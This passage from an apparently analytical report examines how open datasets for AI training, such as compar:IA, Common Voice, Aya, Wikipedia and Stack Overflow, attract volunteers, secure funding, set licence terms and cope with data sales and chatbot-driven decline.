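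The team publishes the data under Etalab 2.0, the French government's standard open licence, which allows commercial use and requires little more than credit. But the team cannot grant rights it doesn't have, and many AI companies prohibit customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. The compar:IA datasets therefore come with an exception for answers from proprietary models and some open-weight ones, which users may analyse and use for evaluation but not for training.

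The exception affects a larger share of the comparisons than of the models, because each comparison contains two answers and a developer needs both. Suppose the site picked pairs at random, with every model equally likely, from the 104 available in February 2026, 75 of which were not proprietary. The chance that neither answer came from a proprietary model would be 75/104 × 74/103, or about 52%. Nearly half of the comparisons would be off limits for preference training, even before counting the restricted open-weight models. The true share depends on how often each model appeared.

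All of the published comparisons are therefore open for testing whether a reward model agrees with French-speaking users, but only some are open for training. The excluded comparisons probably include many of the most valuable ones, since the strongest models are mostly proprietary and a small developer has the most to learn from their answers. The rule is also hard to enforce, because it is rarely possible to tell from a finished model which answers it was trained on. As a result, the rule mainly restricts the developers who choose to follow it.

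The prompts are less of a problem, because visitors wrote them and agreed to their reuse, but a developer who takes only the prompts has to pay for new judgments. NVIDIA avoided the restriction by replacing ChatGPT's answers and negotiating permission from Mistral. compar:IA can't drop proprietary models without losing much of its appeal to visitors. But the French state is a large customer and could ask for training rights when it buys access to models.

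In November 2025 the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2025), an international organisation that keeps a register of open technology, recognised compar:IA as a digital public good. The label has its own criteria, which differ from the economist's definition of a public good. The register lists the project's licence as Apache 2.0, which covers the software, but omits the limits on training. According to the Alliance, the recognition was due to expire on 11 November 2026. The team applied to renew it in September, but the register's log shows no decision since.

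### Who uses the data

By February 2026, 778 people had requested access to the datasets on Hugging Face. The team surveyed those who had requested access by October 2025 and received 25 replies, 68% of them from academics and researchers and 20% from private companies. Eight respondents, about a third, said they used the data to train models.

These figures are weak evidence of how much the data is used. A request for access does not show that anyone used the data, and people who download it from data.gouv.fr, the government's open data site, don't have to make a request. The team also thanks AI laboratories that have used the data without saying so publicly. The best-documented uses are analyses done with the team's cooperation. The start-up Bunka.ai, for instance, sorted more than 175,000 conversations by topic and purpose, and found that people mostly wanted to learn something, get advice,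 create content or look up information.

Researchers could train the same model with and without the unrestricted comparisons and ask French speakers which version they prefer. A preference for the version trained with the comparisons would be much stronger evidence of public value than a count of access requests. Termignon and colleagues report no such experiment, though it would cost little compared with running the site.

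### Whose preferences the votes record

compar:IA does not record age, occupation, education or place of residence. It can detect that a prompt is in French, but not whether the writer lives in Lyon, Brussels or Dakar. Researchers therefore can't compare groups or correct for those that are over-represented. Meta's Community Alignment, with its annotators in five countries, handled this much better.

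Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that their users are probably more interested in AI than the average person. Science, technology and education make up about 32% of the topic labels, which may reflect the site's popularity in schools. Professional work is scarce because people are reluctant to paste a client's contract or a patient's notes into a site that may publish them. The team is considering optional questions about users and separate arenas for particular professions. Optional questions would be a sensible compromise, although the users who answer them may differ from those who don't.

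The older votes may also put open-weight models at a disadvantage, because the team at first ran these models without a system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts), while proprietary models usually came with their own. The team later made its practice more consistent, but the old votes remain in the data, so anyone who combines several years of votes has to account for the change.

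### How secure the money is

A small state project can lose its funding quickly, even when the state itself is in no danger of running out of money. beta.gouv.fr's *betagouv bilan 2025*, from the DINUM programme that supports state start-ups, explains that measures of impact determine every six months whether a team receives further investment. This is a good way to stop services that nobody uses, but it suits an open dataset poorly, because the easier the data is to download without asking, the less the team can find out about its users. Visitor and student numbers are much easier to report, which gives the team a reason to prioritise education over data quality.

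Both of its funders are also under financial pressure. The Assemblée nationale reported that the government's 2026 budget bill cut culture spending by 4.3% from 2025. In June 2026, the trade union CGT Culture warned of further cuts. Its *Nouvelles coupes budgetaires quand le Gouvernement promeut un budget de guerre* (2026) put the planned cancellations in the culture budget at more than €38 million, about 1% of the amount in that bill. compar:IA is far too small to appear in these totals, so they show only that money is tight. There is also no obvious national AI budget to replace this funding. In *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, Boero (2026) could not clearly find in the 2027 budget bill the €655 million that the prime minister had promised for AI in June.

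A decree of 26 November 2026 turns DINUM into a new authority called Ariane from 1 January 2027, according to SFEIR's *Ariane succède à la DINUM et pourra imposer ses outils* (2026). Ariane will be able to require ministries to use its digital tools unless they obtain a temporary exemption. Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems* adds that it will work to improve services shared by public institutions. The effect on compar:IA is unclear. Ariane might give it a more permanent home, but the authority's main powers concern the state's own tools, and compar:IA mostly serves people outside the administration.

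### Denmark and the plan to share control

The team began adapting the site to other languages in November 2025, with pilots in Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania. The Danish version, ai-arenaen.dk, is in use with support from Denmark's digital agency. It offers 35 models, including the Danish chat.dk. The team wants tens of thousands of prompts and votes for each new language, but in February 2026 it had counted only 1,240 items in Danish.

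Danish researchers have already taken on part of the work. The Hugging Face profile of Kenneth C. Enevoldsen, a researcher at Aarhus University, lists a recent update to a separate dataset of Danish reactions, which the group Danish Foundation Models hosts. If France stopped paying, the Danes would have their own data and could run the open-source software themselves, but they would have to pay for the models' answers.

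The expansion still depends on agreements between France and each partner country. The team eventually wants a digital commons with shared governance, but the French Ministry of Culture says on its website that this governance "remains to be defined". Until the partners agree on it, the ministry and DINUM's successor can change the terms, redirect the project or close the French site without asking anyone else. Visitors have no formal say, although they supply the prompts and votes, and many help fund the answers through their taxes.

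## Common Voice: a volunteer dataset with repeated releases

Common Voice is a collection of voice recordings that volunteers have been adding to since 2017. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, runs it and has published new versions every year since 2019. Developers use the recordings to train speech recognition systems, which turn speech into text.

Common Voice contains no preferences, so only some of the lessons from it apply to alignment data. It can show whether volunteers and their hosts will work on an AI dataset for many years, which OpenAssistant's volunteers and hosts did not do. It is a poor guide to keeping feedback current, because recorded speech hardly goes out of date. A recording from 2018 is still good training material for a 2026 model. Recordings are also easier to check than preferences, since a listener only has to decide whether the speaker read the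 sentence correctly.

### From a sentence to a release

A community that wants its language included has to translate the website and collect copyright-free sentences. Originally, this meant translating 610 pieces of text and finding at least 5,000 sentences (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, *Common Voice*, 2019). By 2025 the site had almost 1,800 pieces of text, but translating a fifth of them was enough to start recording (Huaman, Huaman and colleagues, *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice*, 2025). The work can still be slow. *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025), which covers three Kenyan languages, describes a "rather steep on-ramp" that included translating terms such as "database" and "download".

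Volunteers then read the sentences aloud, and others listen to the recordings and vote. Two votes in favour make a recording valid and two against make it invalid, so no recording needs more than three votes. Mozilla also publishes the undecided recordings, in a separate file.

Mozilla released new versions about twice a year at first and has released them roughly every three months since 2022. It also corrects its mistakes, as when version 6.1 fixed faulty demographic information in version 6.0. In December 2025 Mozilla again held back its English collection of unscripted speech because of quality problems.

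### Steady growth overall, but not in each language

Mozilla reports the totals with each release, as in *Common Voice dataset tops 20,000 hours* (2022) and Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025). The table covers scripted speech only.

| Release | Hours | Share validated | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February 2019** | 1,368 | 80% | 19 |
| **December 2020** | 9,283 | 79% | 60 |
| **April 2022** | 20,217 | 74% | 93 |
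| **June 2023** | 28,117 | 66% | 112 |
| **September 2024** | 32,584 | 66% | 131 |
| **December 2025** | 38,932 | 66% | 289 |

A single release in September 2025 increased the number of languages from 137 to 286 but the number of hours by only 6%. The new languages therefore averaged at most about 14 hours each.

More than 50,000 people had contributed to Common Voice by late 2019, and 164,000 by April 2021. The current total is uncertain. Mozilla Foundation's November 2025 press release, *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created, shared*, puts it at over a million in one place and 750,000 in another.

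Datasets for individual languages tend to grow in bursts. Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, had about one hour of speech in 2019. A German government programme then helped launch a Rwandan start-up, Digital Umuganda, which had collected over 1,700 hours by May 2021, according to the Mozilla Foundation. The total reached 2,383 hours in April 2022. Four years later it was 2,384, according to the Kinyarwanda datasheet in Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026). Volunteers have checked nearly all of it, so the dataset may be finished. The Swahili dataset grew from 719 hours to 1,064 over the same four years, but Mozilla Common Voice counts only 392 of those hours as validated.

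The Catalan dataset grew fastest in early 2022, when the Catalan government and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center ran a campaign for it. In a reply to Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice 19.0 Dataset Release*, a volunteer who analysed the releases reported that, each month during the campaign, speakers recorded about 320 hours and about 6,000 new people joined. Afterwards the community mainly checked its recordings.

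The most dramatic case is Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan with more than 60 million speakers. In March 2024, a year after Pashto launched on the site, the dataset had two hours of Pashto speech from nine people. Three months later it had 76 hours from 971 people. *Pashto Common Voice* (Rahman and Rehman, 2026) attributes the jump to interviews on the Pashto service of Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. The number of contributors then levelled off at just under 1,500.

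Pashto jumped a second time in late 2025, from 147 hours to 2,769 in one quarter, which was 87% of all Common Voice's growth in that period. By March 2026 it had 5,314 hours to English's 3,766, although English had twelve times as many speakers. Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash (2026) found in *From Scarcity to Scale* that a small group had made most of the validated Pashto recordings. Pashto's Gini coefficient was 0.941, where 0 means that everyone contributes equally and 1 that one person contributes everything. Contributions are also concentrated in Mozilla Common Voice's March datasheet, where 275 speakers who gave their gender as female account for 63% of the recordings. This looks more like an organised effort by a few hundred people than a wave of casual volunteers, though there seems to be no public explanation.

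### Why people lend their voices

Many volunteers want computers to understand their language. In 2021 none of the voice assistants from Amazon, Apple and Google supported a native African language. The organisers of the Uyghur collection, which has passed 500 hours, told UKIJ that they wanted Uyghur to be "fully represented in the digital era" (*Uyghur Voice Recording Project Reaches 501 Hours on Mozilla Common Voice*). An organiser for Kabyle, a language of northern Algeria, wrote that Mozilla's projects had given it its first speech recognition model.

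The recordings have also improved speech recognition for Pashto speakers. Rahman and Rehman used an ordinary laptop to train Whisper Base, a small OpenAI model, on them. Its error rate was 13.4%, compared with 99% in an earlier evaluation of the model without this training. Rahman and Rehman's test was easier, but that can't explain all of such a large improvement.

Free-riding is still common. Only about one Pashto speaker in 7,000 has recorded anything. But speakers may wait decades for a company to build a dataset, and a few hundred committed people can produce a useful one. English speakers had less reason to help OpenAssistant because they could already use ChatGPT.

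People also have to hear about the project. Rahman and Rehman give much of the credit to a co-organiser who knew which journalists to approach and how to explain the project to them. Their own posts said little about AI training data and focused on how speech technology could help people who are blind or cannot read, though they did not test whether this worked better. In the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a campaigner asked Pashto speakers to record at least ten sentences a day for a week, which most people could do.

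In 2025, Common Voice had 191 hours of speech from only 238 people in Quechua, a family of languages with about seven million speakers in South America. Huaman and colleagues, who collected recordings in the Puno region of Peru, found that expensive internet access and limited digital skills kept people from contributing. They recommend lending out devices and recording offline.

### Layoffs and a new home

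Volunteers record and check the speech, but Mozilla's employees run the platform. In August 2020 Mozilla laid off about 250 people. Scowcroft told volunteers in *Mozilla Org Wide Updates* that Common Voice would go into "maintenance mode", with no new features or community manager, while Mozilla looked for a permanent home for it.

Some volunteers suggested running the community themselves or starting an independent copy of the project. The Kabyle organiser promised to keep contributing "whatever the circumstances". Between June and December 2020, the dataset grew by 28% and gained six languages. A motivated community can evidently do without a manager for half a year if somebody keeps the website running. The period was too short to show what would have happened without any staff.

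In early 2021 the project moved from Mozilla's commercial arm to the non-profit Mozilla Foundation, and then received outside funding. Mozilla (2021) announced $1.5 million from NVIDIA, partly for new staff. The Gates Foundation and the German and British governments gave $3.4 million for work on Swahili, part of which paid for an adviser and three fellows. The staff still call themselves a "tiny team" that depends on grants and partnerships in the Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice 2024 roadmap* (2024).

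Funders also influence which languages grow in the dataset. Development agencies supported Swahili and Kinyarwanda, and a government supported Catalan, while Uyghur and Kabyle relied much more on their own organisers. NVIDIA's gift makes Common Voice another open dataset that has depended on the company, like HelpSteer and, less directly, WildChat.

### Mozilla Data Collective and the new terms

Mozilla releases Common Voice under CC0, which gives up all copyright, so a company may use the recordings without payment or credit. Some communities would like more control. Huaman and colleagues want speakers to understand fully what CC0 means before they contribute, and suggest considering licences that give a community a share of the benefits.

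The foundation responded by opening a second website, Mozilla Data Collective, in September 2025. Dataset owners can choose their own licence there and charge for access. They keep the whole fee, and the buyer pays the site another 5%. Dholuo, one of Kenya's larger languages, now has a Common Voice collection that remains under CC0 and a separate dataset, paid for by Germany's development agency, under a licence designed for African data.

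The new site also changed access to Common Voice itself. In mid-2025 Mozilla Common Voice promised in *Exciting news! Mozilla Data Collective* that older versions would stay on the Common Voice website and only future ones would move. But according to a notice from the Mozilla Foundation on Hugging Face, all Common Voice datasets have been available only through the new site since October 2025. Users need an account and must accept terms that, in the version published by Mozilla Data Collective (2025), require arbitration of disputes. The Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* says Common Voice "continues unchanged", which is true of data collection but not of access.

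The datasheets still list the licence as CC0, but they also forbid users to "re-host or re-share" the data, both of which CC0 allows. A contributor to the forum thread *Explicitly forbidding/limiting TTS usage?* pointed out that Hugging Face had been able to host its own copy regardless of Mozilla's wishes. The ban presumably rests on the website's terms, which bind only those who have accepted them.

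The ban on re-hosting is defensible because a voice can identify a person, and if somebody asks Mozilla to delete a recording, Mozilla can only notify the downloaders it knows about. But the ban weakens one of the main protections of an open dataset. In 2020 volunteers could talk of taking the data elsewhere if Mozilla gave up. Today they could still copy the software and the old versions, but anyone who published a newer version would be breaking the terms. Mozilla could fix this by permitting re-hosting if free access ever ends.

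This has mattered more since Mozilla Data Collective became a separate British company in May 2026. The Mozilla Foundation (2026) has committed up to $10 million to the company and calls it "mission-locked". Mission-locking will protect Common Voice's users only if the mission includes free access to the CC0 datasets.

Language communities do not seem to have protested. Speakers of Basaa and Saraiki welcomed the new site in Mozilla's press release, but Mozilla chose whom to quote. Recording has also continued, and the June 2026 release added 598 hours and four languages, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live*. Most volunteers came to get their language into speech technology, and a login page for developers does not interfere with that.

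### Aya, a single release

Aya also relied on volunteers' loyalty to their languages, but the data it collected was much closer to feedback. The research lab of the AI company Cohere started it in 2023 to train a chatbot in languages that other developers neglected. Volunteers wrote questions and answers in their own languages, edited existing ones and rated one another's work. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in 2024 that 2,997 people in 119 countries had taken part. The dataset they published that February contains about 204,000 examples in 65 languages.

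Like OpenAssistant, the lab used methods such as points, leaderboards and a Discord server to keep people involved. It also appointed ambassadors to recruit and guide speakers of each language, a role much like the Pashto co-organiser's.

Volunteers did most of this work in the second half of 2023, and the dataset does not appear to have had a second edition. The lab released more Aya models but trained them largely on translated and machine-written examples. Once the first model was out, the lab needed fewer new examples from volunteers, though some of them stayed involved by checking translations for a multilingual test.

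### What preference data lacks

Aya's volunteers had much the same motive as Common Voice's, so wanting to see their language served cannot alone explain repeated releases. The clearest difference is that Mozilla kept a platform open after each release and set a date for the next one. A volunteer who lost interest in 2021 could return to the same website in 2024, and speakers of a new language could join at any time. OpenAssistant's history also fits this explanation, though three projects are too few to prove it.

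A preference dataset could have such a platform if someone paid for it. It would cost more than Common Voice because someone would also have to pay for the models' answers. Volunteers should have more reason to contribute in neglected languages than in English, where commercial chatbots already work well. The French government's collection suggests that a larger language can attract contributors too.

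Common Voice has also benefited because its recordings stay useful for a long time. Volunteers are active in different languages at different times, so the total keeps growing even though most languages receive few or no new recordings in any given period. When contributions to a language stop, its existing recordings lose almost none of their value. A preference dataset whose volunteers stopped contributing in 2022 would have lost much of its value by now.

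## Wikipedia: volunteer editors, donors and AI companies

Wikipedia's articles go out of date, whereas Common Voice's recordings hardly do. Volunteers, known as editors, have been updating the encyclopedia since 2001, so it is one of the longest tests of whether a digital commons can stay current. It is also the most studied digital commons, partly because the site keeps a public record of almost every edit. A non-profit, the Wikimedia Foundation, runs the servers and raises the money.

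Nearly everyone who uses Wikipedia free-rides. *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) reports that the German edition had about 1.2 million page views an hour, while some 3,000 people a month made their first edit to an article, or roughly one new editor for every 290,000 page views. Yet Wikipedia as a whole grew from about 35 million articles in 2015 to 65 million in 2026. A commons like this can evidently support a huge number of free-riders as long as a small minority keeps contributing.

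### China's block as a natural experiment

In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia, and most editors in mainland China lost access for about a year. Editors in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still use the site, but as part of a much smaller group. *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2011) compares what these unblocked editors contributed before and after the block. The block was a natural experiment because the government's reasons for it had nothing to do with how motivated the unblocked editors were.

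The simple theory of free-riding predicts that the remaining editors would do more. Suppose an editor in Taipei wants Wikipedia to gain 100 articles a week on Chinese history and doesn't care who writes them. If other people write 95, the editor writes five. If they write only 50, the editor has a reason to write more, because each missing article now matters more. By the same logic, each person should contribute less as a group grows, since they can leave more to others.

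Instead, the unblocked editors cut their contributions by 42.8% on average. Zhang and Zhu explain this by social benefits, which grow with both the amount a person contributes and the number of people in the group. After the block, each editor's improvements to the encyclopedia mattered more because fewer others were editing, but they also brought a smaller audience and less recognition. The loss of social benefits had the stronger effect, and the editors who cared most about those benefits cut back the most.

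The block took away readers and fellow editors at the same time, so it is hard to know which loss discouraged people more. Some may also have had less to do, because much editing consists of correcting or extending what somebody else has just written. Under any of these explanations, the result still contradicts the prediction that people work harder when their group is smaller. But the study covers only people who were already contributing, so it does not explain why most readers never edit.

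Among feedback datasets, the result applies best to those whose contributors can see one another. OpenAssistant's volunteers had a leaderboard, a chat server and each other's answers to respond to. Once some of them left, the rest may have found the work less rewarding, which could help explain why contributions fell so steeply after the first release. Visitors to Arena or compar:IA vote alone and come mainly for the chatbots' answers, so they would probably not notice if half the other voters disappeared. Those sites are less exposed to this kind of collapse, but they also can't count on growth to make each person contribute more.

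### Why promising newcomers stopped staying

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked in March 2007, when 56,400 people made at least five edits, and then began to fall. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2012), Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues blame much of the decline on how the community had learned to protect its articles.

To rule out the possibility that newcomers had simply got worse, the researchers and some experienced editors read the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. They could not see when the edits were made. They sorted the newcomers into vandals, jokers, people who were trying but made mistakes, and people whose edits were valuable, and counted the last two groups as desirable. The desirable share fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, and then stayed about the same. The community's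 treatment of these people changed much more:

| Desirable newcomers who joined in | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| **Had an edit undone in their first session** | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| **Were still editing two months later** | 25.6% | 11.7% |

The second figure never recovered. Over the whole period, desirable newcomers whose first edits were undone had about 39% lower odds of staying, after controlling for the year and how much each person had edited.

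Software made rejecting edits faster and less personal. Volunteers had built programs to deal with widespread vandalism, and by mid-2008 three quarters of new users received their first message from an automated or semi-automated tool. One such tool, Huggle, shows an editor a queue of suspicious edits to accept or reject with a single click. When newcomers asked why their edits had been removed, Huggle users replied only 7% of the time, compared with 56% in 2010 for editors who had undone an edit by hand. The rules also became harder to change. The community adopted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005, and people made only 16 proposals in 2011.

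Rejection can't directly account for most of the fall, though Halfaker and colleagues make a good case that it drives people away. The share of desirable newcomers who had an edit undone rose by about 12 percentage points. If all of those additional newcomers left, and about a quarter would otherwise have stayed, the share who stayed would have dropped by about three points, but it dropped by 14. Deleted articles, warning messages and later rejections probably account for some of the rest, and the researchers also found that newcomers became less likely to stay over the years for reasons other than rejection. The Signpost (2020), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, described research in which many wikis grew, peaked and declined in similar ways, whatever their language or subject. Huggle cannot have caused that pattern, though many communities may become stricter as they have more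 to protect.

Strict filtering is more likely to drive contributors away from a feedback project if they find out that their work was rejected. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote whole answers and lost points when reviewers marked these as spam. An honest beginner penalized for picking the wrong language tag could easily have taken offence. Somebody who clicks on the better of two answers never learns whether a filter later removed the vote, so strict filtering drives away few contributors on such a site. It can still do harm, because an unusual opinion may look like a careless click, and the person who held it has no chance to object. A project that asks for written reasons, which keep their value longer than bare votes, would benefit from having a person answer newcomers' complaints.

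### A symbolic award for newcomers

Gallus tested whether a symbolic award would keep newcomers editing the German-language Wikipedia. She and a group of respected editors set up the monthly "Edelweiss with Star", a picture and a message posted on the winner's discussion page. The award carried no money, and because most editors use pseudonyms, it could do little for anyone's career.

Every month from September 2012 to July 2013, a program picked new editors who had made at least two edits over at least five days. Gallus then checked about 500 accounts one by one to exclude vandals, advertisers and duplicates. From the roughly 370 who were left, she chose 150 winners at random. The winners didn't know they had been chosen at random, and the others probably didn't know the award existed. Any later difference between the two groups was therefore due to either the award or chance.

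Among the 4,007 newcomers in the experiment, 42% of the winners were active in the following month, compared with 35% of the others. For work on articles alone, the figures were 36% and 32%. The winners remained more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters, so the award did more than make them edit sooner.

The gain was modest in absolute terms. Each month's 150 awards kept about ten extra newcomers active, or six if only article work counts, and required a great deal of checking. But winners were also more willing to take part in discussions and other behind-the-scenes work. This may be the more useful finding for open datasets, since OpenAssistant was shorter of maintainers than of labellers.

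A feedback site could copy the award only if it knew who its contributors were. compar:IA doesn't ask visitors to create accounts, which protects their privacy but prevents the site from identifying whom to reward. OpenAssistant's volunteers could see themselves earning points with each task, whereas Gallus never published a target, so nobody had a reason to produce large amounts of poor work to win. Her winners had also already returned to Wikipedia at least once, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who make three comparisons and leave.

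### Who pays and who decides

The Wikimedia Foundation gets most of its money from small donations, raised largely through banners on Wikipedia. Its audited accounts show revenue of $185.4 million in the year to June 2024, of which $168.2 million was contributions. Salaries and benefits cost $106.8 million. Beutler Ink's *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might* reports from the tax filings that revenue rose by about $20 million the following year. The Signpost (2025) lists that year's revenue as a record.

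A separate endowment is meant to keep the sites running if donations fall. It received $11.9 million in donations in 2024–25, nearly $2 million more than planned. None of the volunteer projects for alignment data has had anything comparable, and OpenAssistant might have found successors more easily if it could have promised them a salary.

However, visible savings can make fundraising harder. In December 2026, an appeal to British readers mentioned the rising cost of hardware. Critics on social media asked why an organisation with a reported $328 million in assets needed their money, according to *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (International Business Times UK, 2026). That sum would cover salaries at the 2023–24 level for about three years if none of it were spent on servers. The reserve is comfortable but not extravagant for an organisation that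 has promised to keep a reference work online indefinitely.

Donors get no say over the articles. The editors write and enforce the content rules, and the Foundation's staff mostly run the technology, give legal help and raise money. A company that dislikes the article about itself can't get it changed by threatening to cancel a gift, because the people who receive the gift don't decide what the article contains. Arena lacks this protection because the companies it ranks are also its customers.

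Editors have little control over the money. In June 2026 The Signpost (2026) reported that the Foundation had disbanded its Community Tech team, which built tools that editors had asked for. A month later The Signpost carried an opinion piece asking for 25% of donations to be spent on the community, which would have been about $42 million at the 2023–24 level. The Foundation's paid staff can keep the servers running without volunteers' consent, but the Foundation depends on volunteers for all the content. Editors therefore have a strong case for a formal vote on at least the part of the budget that is meant to support them.

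### More crawlers and fewer readers

AI companies have trained their models on Wikipedia for years. Training does not use up the text, but Wikipedia's servers have limited capacity, and automated programs can leave less of it for human readers.

Crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, are particularly expensive to serve because they request pages that few people read. If millions of people look up a new pope on the same day, Wikipedia can serve nearly all of them from temporary copies stored close to them. A crawler requests every page, including thousands that nobody has opened for months, and requests for those pages have to travel to a main data centre. Bots made up 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*. If both figures covered the same requests, a bot's page view would be about three and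 a half times as likely to be expensive as a person's.

Demand for images and other media grew by half between January 2024 and April 2025, according to a Wikimedia Foundation post republished by The Signpost (2025). Most of the growth came from programs collecting openly licensed pictures for AI models. The Foundation did not say how much this traffic cost, but said that handling it took significant staff time. The traffic also left less spare capacity for sudden surges of human readers.

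At the same time, human page views from March to August 2025 were 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025). The Foundation attributed the fall partly to search engines that answer questions with AI summaries, often drawing on Wikipedia. Human visits have also become harder to count because some bots imitate people. A surge of apparent readers from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to come from such bots.

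An 8% fall is small, but Wikipedia finds its new editors and most of its donors among its readers. Zhang and Zhu's result suggests that existing editors may also do less when their audience shrinks. The Chinese block was far more abrupt, so there is no reason to expect contributions to fall by 43% this time. Still, an AI company that uses Wikipedia to answer questions without sending readers there is free-riding and also weakening the process that keeps the articles current.

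In October 2026 the Foundation asked a court to help with this, submitting a brief in the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of the newspaper's articles (Wright, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*). The Foundation argued that training should count as fair use, which US copyright law permits without the owner's consent, but that fetching pages to answer a user's question should not. Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, adds that such a ruling would require chatbots that fetch pages to obey the pages' licences. For Wikipedia, that would mean giving credit, which could bring some readers back.

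The position suits Wikipedia better than it would suit a preference dataset. Wikipedia's share-alike licence requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to release it on the same terms. If training is fair use, a company that only trains on the material can ignore that condition, at least in the United States. People rarely look up individual preference comparisons through a chatbot, so a preference dataset's maintainers would gain almost nothing from stricter rules on retrieval.

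### Wikimedia Enterprise

Since 2021 the Foundation has offered companies a paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise. It delivers Wikipedia's content at high speed and in large volumes, with reliability guarantees. It also makes the content easier for software to use, for example by separating an article's tables and references from its text. Everyone already has permission to use the articles, so customers are paying for the service.

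The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Enterprise Financial Report* shows that the service first made a profit over a full year in 2024–25:

| Year to June | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue** | $3.4 million | $8.3 million |
| **Expenses** | $3.8 million | $4.4 million |
| **Profit or loss after tax** | −$0.4 million | $3.9 million |

By then it had paid back what the Foundation had spent on it. It had 13 commercial customers, including some on trial and some that paid in kind, and they supplied 4% of the Foundation's revenue. The target for the following year was growth of at least 10%, to a little over $9 million.

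Larger AI companies have since become customers. In January 2026, on Wikipedia's 25th anniversary, the Foundation announced partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* notes that the financial terms were not disclosed and calls such partnerships a chief source of revenue alongside donations, though they were far from that in the latest published accounts. According to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), by July 2026 the Foundation was charging Google and Meta and slowing down certain scrapers.

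Paid contracts are a reasonable answer to one kind of free-riding. Heavy users cause most of the expensive traffic, and a contract moves that traffic to a service they pay for, so readers' donations no longer subsidise it. But these users pay only for delivery. A company can still download the articles and train on them without contributing to the work of writing them, and the editors receive no share of the fees.

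### Whether the money brings dependence

Enterprise is currently too small to give AI companies much power over Wikipedia. If every customer left, the Foundation would lose about $3.9 million after savings on the service's costs, which is less than 2% of its revenue. Scraping would probably increase too, but the encyclopedia would survive.

The Foundation has also decided in advance that Enterprise may supply no more than 30% of the Foundation's yearly revenue. This principle dates from 2021 and became formal policy in May 2025. The trustees receive notice of unusually large or risky contracts before they are signed, and staff review paying customers for possible harm to human rights. These safeguards are better than those Arena's voters have, but customers may remain anonymous and outsiders can't see what each one pays.

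Under the 30% limit, Enterprise could still grow to about $85 million, ten times its size in 2025, if other income stayed the same. Losing a few large customers would then force serious cuts. If AI summaries kept so many readers away that other income halved, Enterprise could bring in at most about $43 million, just when the Foundation most needed the money. The trustees might then be tempted to raise the limit, and the Foundation can change its own rule, just as Arena can change its promises about data.

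Slowing down scrapers creates a less obvious conflict of interest. The Foundation needs to do it to protect its servers, but worse free access also makes the paid service easier to sell. A university laboratory without a budget might find the free version slower or less complete each year, even though the licence hadn't changed. The Foundation could guard against this by committing to a minimum standard of free bulk access and reporting every year whether it had met it.

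Editors are also protected because anyone may copy the whole encyclopedia and continue it elsewhere. A group of Spanish-language editors did this in 2002, when they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising. A copy today would need money for servers and would struggle to attract readers, so this is a last resort. But the possibility gives the Foundation a reason to keep the volunteers on its side. Arena's owners don't have this reason, because they keep most of its votes private.

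On balance, paid access has so far helped to keep Wikipedia open, mainly because the Foundation sells a service around content that it can't take back. The maintainers of a feedback dataset could sell a similar service, but they would have much less to offer, because a company needs to download the file only once, while Wikipedia changes every second. Customers would have a reason to keep paying only if the maintainers kept adding new judgments.

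## Stack Overflow: contributors after chatbots and data sales

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers have answered one another's questions without pay since 2008. Readers vote on the answers, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. The site is the largest of the 173 question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network. The investment group Prosus has owned the network's operating company since 2021. AI developers trained chatbots on the answers, and programmers now ask the chatbots most of their questions. Stack Overflow received 1,442 new questions in July 2026, down from 207,204 in March 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*.

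### Votes as early preference data

Two answers to the same question with different numbers of votes form a ready-made comparison, and Stack Exchange had millions of these before ChatGPT existed. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic's researchers trained reward models on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on purpose-made human feedback. This first stage reduced the number of purpose-made comparisons needed and often made the reward models more accurate.

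To score an answer, the researchers added 1 to its votes, took the base-2 logarithm and rounded the result, so an answer with 7 votes scored 3 and one with 15 scored 4. They then added a point if the asker had accepted the answer. In 2023 Hugging Face used the same formula to build an open preference dataset from millions of Stack Exchange questions.

Votes are a crude measure of answer quality, partly because an early answer has more time to collect them. People wrote the answers, so the comparisons are off-policy for every model, as OpenAssistant's rankings are. But many of the voters knew the subject, and some had tried the code. AI developers got this expert judgment for free, as a by-product of programmers helping each other. New votes depend on people continuing to ask questions in public.

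### How much of the decline chatbots explain

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow began to fall around 2014, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*. By November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, it had fallen to 108,563 (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*). The site had therefore lost nearly half of its peak question volume before ChatGPT's release.

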